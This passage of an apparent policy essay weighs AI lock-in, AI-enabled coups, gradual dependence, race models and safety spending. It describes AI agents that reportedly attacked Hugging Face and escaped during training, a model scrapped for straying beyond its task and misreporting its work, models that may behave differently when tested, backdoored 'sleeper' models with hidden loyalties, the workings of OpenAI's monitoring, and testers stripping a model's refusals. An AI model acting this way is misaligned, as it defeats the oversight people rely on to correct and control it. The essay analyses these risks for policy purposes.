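The models may also be censored. In a 2026 study, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused to answer much more often, and gave shorter and less accurate answers when they did reply. Someone in China who wants to investigate an official may therefore find that the AI assistant on their phone will not discuss him. Open-weight models could help, but police who find one on a phone can treat it as evidence.

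## Which outcomes are hardest to reverse

Lock-in comes in degrees. A government that watches its citizens with AI is harder to remove, but a lost war, a split among its leaders or an economic crisis may still bring it down. We can roughly measure lock-in by who could reverse an outcome, what they would have to sacrifice, and how long it would take. A clinic's managers could replace a poor scheduling program within months, for the price of a better one. Removing a dictator may take an army or a mass uprising, and many people could die. In the most extreme cases, nobody alive could reverse the outcome.

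Formal definitions of lock-in focus on extreme cases. *What is lock-in* quotes one under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's narrower definition starts from a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top, and counts its values as locked in if that body is an AGI whose values stay the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates existential risks from catastrophic ones by whether recovery is possible. A contract with a software supplier could bind a hospital for ten years without meeting any of these standards.

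### An institution that outlasts its founders

Institutions usually change or collapse in the end. Their founders die, successors disagree about what the founders wanted, and rivals overthrow them. Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove all these causes of change. An institution could then pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue only that this would be technically feasible, and it requires four steps:

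1. The institution records its goals. Computers can copy data exactly and correct errors in the copies. If the goals are too subtle to write down, the institution could store AI systems, or even digital copies of human minds, that understand them well enough to judge new cases.
2. AI systems do the institution's work and reliably pursue those goals.
3. The institution prevents its AI systems from drifting. It could compare them with the stored originals, or consult a fresh copy about each hard case and reset it afterwards.
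4. The institution becomes strong enough to defeat any rival, and keeps copies in so many places that no natural disaster could destroy them all.

A state with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million. Copying greatly reduces the risk from physical threats. If ten sites each had an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year would be 1 in 100 billion billion.

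Copies of a guardian AI don't protect against correlated failure, because a situation that led one to misread its goals would probably mislead the others too. Resetting the guardians also keeps them from learning, which could put an institution at a disadvantage against rivals that let their AI learn. But if an AI's goals are mixed up with its habits and knowledge, as people's seem to be, it may be impossible to let it learn without letting its goals change.

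The second step requires people to know how to make very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intended, which is the problem that worries Carlsmith. If they can't do this, they won't choose what lasts, but a system that escaped their control could use the same methods to preserve its own goals.

The fourth step is mainly political. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. So lock-in could begin with a treaty. Even a well-meant treaty could prevent later generations from correcting its drafters' moral mistakes. Without such an agreement, one power would have to dominate the rest, and Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike on a nuclear state would apply.

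Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he admitted that lock-in was a weak part of his case, that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-In*, by Finnveden and colleagues, has since supplied the detailed argument, but nobody has run an institution of this kind for even a year.

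### How a few people could seize power

A much smaller group might try to gain such power by force. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed many people to cooperate. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Within about three hours, 190 lawmakers had got into the building and voted unanimously to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said the vote was possible partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that fully obeyed those orders might have kept the lawmakers out.

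*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could make the cooperation of soldiers and officials unnecessary. In one, leaders replace them with AI that obeys only the leaders. Coups have often succeeded with a small part of the army, so a leader might not need to automate all of it. This route depends on deployment, since a state has to put AI throughout its armed forces and ministries before it can do without the people who might refuse.

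Their second mechanism is a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company could train a model to serve him secretly while behaving normally in tests. If the armed forces then used the model to control their robots, he could turn those robots against the government. The loyalty could also spread to later models, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors and so have many opportunities to pass it on. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

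Experiments support part of this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A year later, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Neither study involved a model trained to be loyal to a person, but the results suggest that outsiders who can only question a model may miss a hidden loyalty.

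The third mechanism is exclusive access, where a few people could have sole use of systems that are far better than everyone else's at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking. They would not need to hide anything in the models. They could use their advantage to gain money, allies and influence until they were able to stage a coup or take power without one.

Governments are already getting access to frontier models before the public. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a 2026 executive order that lets companies volunteer their frontier models for government use during a 30-day period before release. It predicts that American developers will stay private but come to resemble defence contractors, and that armed forces which depend on their models will demand the right to override the developers. China's government can compel cooperation more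 easily, but a heavy-handed takeover could drive away a laboratory's best researchers. A month of early access is far from a monopoly on superhuman AI, but it gives officials an advantage over the legislators and journalists who are supposed to check them.

### Safeguards against a coup, and objections

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their models to refuse to help with a coup, including one ordered by the company's own leaders. They also want developers to monitor how staff use the strongest models, let auditors search models for hidden loyalties, and share access with several independent bodies. They say governments should require military AI to obey the law rather than any individual, and should buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. They oppose merging frontier development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

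The safeguards have weaknesses. A rule that military AI must obey the law is less useful if a would-be dictator appoints the people who interpret the law. Sharing the strongest models could help criminals, though a developer could give courts, legislatures and allied governments access without releasing a model to the public. Having several suppliers offers little protection if one person controls the network that connects their products.

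Critics can also question whether a coup of this kind would get far. Armed forces take years to adopt new equipment, so officers and legislators would have time to notice that a leader was making them unnecessary. A company's own engineers would have to miss a loyalty hidden in its AI model. Exclusive access may also be brief, since open-weight models trail the best public models by only a few months. Unreleased models may be further ahead, though.

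Another objection is that coups and AI takeovers may not be separate dangers. If a human coup replaced an AI takeover that would otherwise have happened, preventing coups would do less to make the world safe. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* disagreed, arguing that a coup would increase the danger of an AI takeover because someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with weapons and can't easily use people to supervise it. That would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

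The strongest objection is that a coup may not be permanent. It puts one group in charge of one country, where the group still faces foreign powers, economic trouble and quarrels among its own members. Dictatorships have usually ended when these problems became severe enough. AI could reduce the quarrels by replacing quarrelling members, and it could keep enforcing a ruler's goals after the ruler's death, but it would not remove the foreign powers. A coup in the United States or China would be harder to reverse than one in a small state, because the new regime would start with a large share of the world's computing power and weapons.

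### Lost skills and embedded software

Dependence on widely deployed AI usually develops gradually, without a sudden seizure of control. It grows as people get out of practice, organisations build other software around a model, and competitors buy from the same few suppliers.

The loss of skill may begin quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish medical centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the fall. Grey and Segerie call dependence on AI for mental tasks "enfeeblement" and see it as one way societies could gradually lose control.

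Hospitals could reverse the loss of skill by having doctors practise without AI. In 2013, American aviation regulators similarly urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Practice is easier to arrange while experienced doctors are still available to teach. If a hospital waits until they have retired, it will have to rebuild the skill from textbooks and other hospitals, which could take years.

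Software can be hard to remove even after everyone knows it is faulty. The British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in 1999, and went on to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches over shortfalls that Horizon reported. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in the system could cause false shortfalls. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025, because thousands of branches needed it every day and attempts to replace it had failed. Horizon is not AI, but removing an AI agent that handles a hospital's orders, records and bills could become just as difficult.

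Switching AI suppliers is harder when many companies use the same one. One company can usually move to a rival's product, but if a whole industry has to leave the same supplier at once, there may not be enough engineers or computing power. Customers of a closed model can also lose it overnight, as happened when the US government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Claude Fable 5, an episode The Cairo Review describes. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the developer or its government decides.

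### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarised its warning that removing the models will take several years and cost taxpayers billions if they become entrenched.

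The chairmen base that warning on what happened with telecoms equipment. In their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they recall that a House committee warned about the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE in 2012. Small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI could be worse because companies can adapt and rename a model, which makes it hard to trace. But they estimate that replacing such models can take "months of work", whereas replacing the equipment took years.

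The US lawmakers' own case studies also suggest that switching is often quick. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each of which cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash told investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could stop most other uses almost immediately.

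Chinese models may be harder to find than to replace. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on one from Moonshot, which the public learned only after an independent developer identified it. A company that buys such a product may not know that it depends on a Chinese model. The chairmen's proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would make it faster to remove models later, whichever country they came from.

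The chairmen also have a political interest in the conclusion. They want to build American open-weight models through a national effort and keep Chinese ones out of federal contract work. One of them leads a committee created to counter the Chinese Communist Party. The subtitle of the press release, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted". The DoorDash details are more convincing than the Huawei comparison, partly because they weaken the chairmen's case.

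The report also describes a danger that is harder to reverse, the release of the models themselves. Airbnb can stop using Qwen, but nobody can recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. The House Homeland Security Committee says that in September 2026 an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, only five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the Zhipu model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

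### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People could also give up control on purpose. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) describes a dispute about whether people should eventually let superintelligent AI make some of society's decisions. Some people inside Anthropic reportedly thought this could happen. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of human "agency and control".

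Dario Amodei denied the same day that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling the suggestion "absurd" and saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. The Straits Times noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. All three companies compete for customers and political support, so the exchange is better evidence of what their leaders want to be seen to believe than of what they will build.

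*Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks giving it more freedom is often desirable for particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job losses or its ability to develop stronger AI without people.

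The distinction is useful, but many tasks involve power over people. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to help choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate, and its officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Scoring claims is a task, but the program was also part of how the state governed those parents. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament eventually exposed the scandal, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The Netherlands could change course because people outside the tax authority still had the power and knowledge to intervene, although many families had already lost their savings or homes.

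### Slow dependence and sudden seizure

The answers to the three questions are very different for the outcomes of the two strategies. Only the first time listed in the table comes from a company's own estimate, and the rest are rough judgements.

| Outcome | Who could undo it | Main cost | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company relies on one embedded model | The company | Engineers' work | Up to six months |
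| Doctors lose a skill | Hospitals and medical schools | Retraining and slower treatment | Months to years |
| An industry relies on one supplier | Companies and regulators together | Possibly billions of dollars | Years |
| A dangerous model is freely available | Nobody, though defenders can adapt | Better security everywhere | Years |
| A small group seizes one country with AI | Foreign powers or disloyal insiders | Possibly a war | Possibly decades |
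| An AI-run institution controls the world | Possibly nobody | Unknown | Possibly never |

The outcomes in the first three rows come mainly from pervasive deployment, and people would usually have several chances to correct them. China, for example, slowed robotaxi deployment within weeks by freezing new permits. The outcomes in the last two rows require much more capable AI, and a failed response might leave nobody able to try again.

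How much weight a hard-to-reverse outcome deserves depends on its probability as well as its duration. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pervasive deployment had a 50% chance of causing a dependence that took ten years to undo, and concentrated frontier capability had a 1% chance of producing a dictatorship. The expected length of the dependence would be five years, and the dictatorship would have to last 500 years to match it. But a year under a dictator is worse than a year with an unwanted supplier. If it were ten times as bad, the dictatorship would need to last only 50 years. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years without AI, so the risk of dictatorship could outweigh the risk of dependence even if permanent lock-in were impossible.

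Gradual dependence on AI can also make a sudden seizure of power harder to reverse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, soldiers hesitated and lawmakers got into the parliament building to vote it down. A country that had already automated its police, its ministries and much of its army, even if only to save money, would have fewer people in a position to resist in these ways. Gradual disempowerment would therefore matter well before it was complete, because the people the state no longer needed would also be those who could have stopped a coup.

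## How each strategy shapes spending on safety

Safeguards could make most of these outcomes less likely, but someone has to pay for them in advance. The two strategies lead to spending on different kinds of safeguards because they bring different failures and the costs fall on different organisations.

A frontier developer worries mainly about what one very capable model might do. It pays for alignment research, to make the model behave as its developers and users intend, and for containment, to limit what it can reach during training and testing. It also tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, and the results can require further spending. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found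 capability thresholds in nine companies' policies. A maker of modest systems could adopt the same kind of policy and spend almost nothing on it, because its models would never reach a threshold.

A country that deploys modest AI everywhere has more to fear from faulty products, weak passwords and slow repairs. It needs product standards, computer security and incident response teams that can notice a failure, stop it and restore the service. Organisations have to repeat much of this work at every site, whereas one improvement to a model's training reaches every copy. At a hypothetical cost of $20,000 a year to secure an agent at one clinic, 10,000 clinics would need $200 million a year. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy proposal from October 2026, would have governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they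 control. That is sensible, since OpenAI can't manage a clinic's passwords, but it means customers pay for some of the security themselves.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain why frontier developers might spend too little on safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When μ is small, capability matters little, and a weak team can easily beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.

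Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both begin with total safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team then cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, a gain of about 0.01. The cut also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting until a win is worth only half as much and the gain no longer exceeds the loss. At that point *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both teams are also worse off, because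 each one's chance of building a successful AI has fallen from 50% to 25%.

The general result for teams that know nothing about capabilities is:

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
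| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages depend on invented inputs, so only the pattern matters. More rivals and more enmity both raise the risk, except that extra teams can lower it when skill matters much more than cutting corners and teams know only their own capability. This is because the winner will probably be good enough not to need shortcuts.

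Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of only 0.3.

For frontier AI, these results favour a few developers on good terms over many hostile ones. They matter less for mass deployment, because a company that releases a clinic scheduling tool six months late can still sell it.

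### What the race model leaves out

Some precautions improve the product, although Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a team down. OpenAI trained a language model with human feedback, a technique developed partly by safety researchers, and reported in 2022 that human raters preferred its answers to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times larger.

The race model also leaves out customers and inspectors. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that someone discovers a team's missing precautions. If that happens, nobody adopts the team's product and it earns nothing that round. Otherwise, teams share the market in proportion to their speed. If skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, it would take two-thirds of the market against a careful rival instead of half. Ignoring any prize for finishing first, skipping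 precautions would then lower the team's expected earnings once the chance of discovery passes 25%. Inspectors can buy and test a robotaxi or a diagnostic tool, but not a model that has never left the laboratory.

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety once, whereas real companies can watch each other and respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance. The firms stop racing if the shared risk of disaster is high enough. Hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain, because a company deciding whether to honour a deal needs to know whether its rival is honouring it. That need explains the apparent conflict with the finding that ignorance is safest.

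People in a laboratory game behaved much as these models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they responded to what their opponent had done in previous rounds. Their attitude to risk alone did not explain their choices. A game is a weak guide to how a company's board would behave with billions of dollars at stake, but it supports the idea that companies that are behind cut spending on safety first.

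Companies could change these incentives by promising to give away much of any enormous profit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds this promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues and finds that companies gain from joining in a wide range of cases, because a smaller prize gives them less reason to cut corners. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that countries misjudge their own interests when they treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. If one country's racing makes its opponent more likely to race, holding back can be in its own interest.

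### OpenAI's pauses and their cost

In August 2026 OpenAI voluntarily slowed down, which a team in the race model would avoid doing. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays" but gives no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that investigating the attack had used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. That is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that frontier companies are together investing in AGI, according to The Wire China. The delay to training probably cost OpenAI much more than the investigation.

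OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

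OpenAI's monitoring uses computing equal to 20% of the computing it monitors, not 20% of the company's total. The company did not disclose how much it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If it monitored a tenth of its inference, the monitoring would use the equivalent of 2% of its total inference computing. In 2023, OpenAI also pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that much. The 2026 monitoring is a firmer commitment, because OpenAI requires it for specific kinds of training and testing that are already under way.

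After a second escape in September, OpenAI paused training again until 1 October. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during that pause, argued that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November the company described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models offline, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Stopping the escaped model in September took two and a half hours.

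OpenAI also confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The cancellation is better evidence of restraint than a policy document, because OpenAI gave up sales. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it may have lost only a few weeks of revenue.

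Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not follow, arguing that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so it could have used every chip it spent on monitoring to serve customers instead.

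OpenAI later proposed common rules that would require every developer to show that its safeguards work before passing agreed capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI reasons that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. That fits the race model, where both teams would gain from a binding promise to be careful. Such rules would also suit a company that had already absorbed the losses from its own pauses. The proposal does not yet specify the threshold or how to pass the first check, which would test how well people can monitor a model.

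### Resignations and safety ratings

Some of the people closest to this work think it falls far short. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, by Digital Market Reports (October 2026), reports the company's response that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

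Robinson's criticism deserves particular weight because he worked on the documents that outsiders rely on to judge OpenAI's safety. But resignations are a biased sample, since satisfied employees rarely announce that they are staying, and neither man's departure shows how much either company spends on safety.

Independent ratings are more systematic. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of outside experts to grade developers. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies (xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades predate the 2026 incidents and the spending that followed. They also depend heavily on what companies publish and on precautions against frontier risks, so they are a poor guide to whether a company's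 software is safe in a clinic.

### What customers pay for

Developers have another reason to spend on safety if customers refuse to buy unsafe products. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, predicts that this pressure will vary with the buyer. Governments and businesses tend to be more cautious than consumers, who often can't tell how safe a product is and don't bear some of the harm it causes. When a developer uses a model internally, no outside customer can object, and governments may struggle to find out what is happening.

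Frontier developers use their most powerful models internally first, and both of OpenAI's escapes happened during its own training and testing. Customer pressure is therefore weakest where, on the first view, the danger is greatest. That pressure should be stronger under pervasive deployment, because many buyers are hospitals, factories and public offices that would have to deal with the consequences of a failure. But AI Plus also promotes virtual teachers and emotional companionship, whose users may be children or lonely people who can't check the product.

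Even a careful business customer pays mainly to protect itself. A factory will want a model that controls its machines reliably, but it has little reason to pay extra for a different model from the one its competitors use just to make a correlated failure less likely. Government customers aren't always cautious. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude than Anthropic was willing to accept.

CNAS recommends that governments change these incentives through disclosure rules, clearer legal liability, insurance and their own purchasing. It wants companies to tell the government about severe risks from models they use only internally, since no buyer will ask about those. CNAS also warns that in a concentrated market, a government may be unable to discipline a supplier that has become too big to fail, while in a fragmented market, it is harder to control access to powerful AI or agree on good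 practice. The paper draws on dozens of interviews but does not try to measure how much any type of customer has changed a developer's spending.

### Product standards in China

China's safety rules mostly suit a country deploying AI widely. TC260, the standards committee, issued basic security requirements for public generative AI services in 2024, and they have since become a national standard. The 2024 version requires a provider to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

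A provider can run these tests cheaply and repeat them after every update, and a regulator can check the results. But the first category on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", so part of what Chinese companies spend on safety pays for censorship. The regulations these requirements support also exempt AI that a company does not offer to the public, so, like the customers CNAS describes, they put little pressure on a laboratory testing a powerful model in private.

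The second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, includes loss of control and grades an application's risk by its setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. It therefore accounts for both capability and breadth, which most American company policies don't. But the framework is guidance, and companies that ignore it face no penalties. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University draw a similar distinction in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, listing loss of control and poorly understood models as technical risks, and terrorism, biosecurity and deepfakes as risks of application.

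China's counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities and institutes. It launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris, and its first document proposed international cooperation to prevent "substantial AI risks", according to The Wire China. The international network of safety institutes does not include Chinese bodies, which makes it harder for the two sides to share tests.

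Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, found in its 2025 review that China had issued at least as many national AI standards in the first half of that year as in the previous three years combined. It also found that the number of Chinese research papers on frontier safety had more than doubled in a year. These counts don't show how much companies spend or whether anyone follows the advice, and the D grades of Chinese developers suggest that precautions at the frontier lag behind. One exception is that Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, though content tests would not have required it.

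### Whether safety work carries over

Spending on frontier safety could protect everyone if the results spread as fast as the capabilities do. Training with human feedback did spread, and most chatbots now depend on it. Monitoring may spread less easily. Detectors that read a model's internal activity need access to its parameters, so a hospital that rents a closed model has to rely on the supplier to run them. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model could run its own, but it would have to find the staff and pay for the extra computing. Cheap deployment is attractive because it avoids these costs. People who download a model may also be able to undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

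Frontier research also leaves out much of what goes wrong in ordinary use. A perfectly aligned model can still recommend the wrong dose if a clinic connects it to outdated records, and its developer would probably never hear about the mistake.

There is more evidence of knowledge moving in the opposite direction, from other industries to frontier AI developers. After the Hugging Face attack, much of OpenAI's spending went to ordinary computer security. It isolated programs from each other and from the internet, removed shared services that an attacker could exploit, reduced standing access rights and improved its security logs. Banks and hospitals have needed these measures for decades. OpenAI also borrowed the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

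OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. Unlike an aircraft, a model might behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. A bank of 2,000 questions can therefore find a chatbot's careless errors but fail to reveal that a capable model answers differently outside the test. Security practices learned from mass deployment help to contain a frontier model, but its developer also has to pay for alignment research that clinics and car makers have had no reason to fund.

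## What expert probability estimates show

Governments choosing between AI safeguards have to rely partly on expert judgement, because nobody can measure the frequency of catastrophes that have not happened yet. Most earlier surveys asked experts about the danger of AI as a whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons.

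### How the experts made their estimates

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts gave probabilities only for risks they knew well, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

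The catastrophic level includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, authoritarian lock-in, or a total surveillance state. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to judge it by the most severe, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, so a risk could count as catastrophic because of financial losses alone. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would qualify, even if AI made society better off overall.

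Experts also seem to have used the scale differently. At least one treated $20 billion a year in scams as catastrophic, apparently because five such years add up to $100 billion. Others probably imagined a single disaster, so the same percentage could refer to thousands of small frauds or one engineered pandemic.

### The estimates

The table shows the average probability that experts gave to catastrophic harm by 2030.

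| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

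The first five risks had the highest average severity across all five levels. Environmental harm and misalignment (AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's) had lower averages, but experts thought both were more likely than false information to be catastrophic. The figures for environmental harm (17%) and false information (7%) are less certain than the rest because they come from an article on the trade news site PPC Land that misidentifies the experts' most common concern.

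The intervals show how much an average might change with a different sample of experts, not how wrong the experts might be. The intervals overlap so much that the order of the first few risks means little.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%. These were the four in the table, at 11% or 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%. The other 19, including overreliance on AI and multi-agent risks, were between 5% and 10%.

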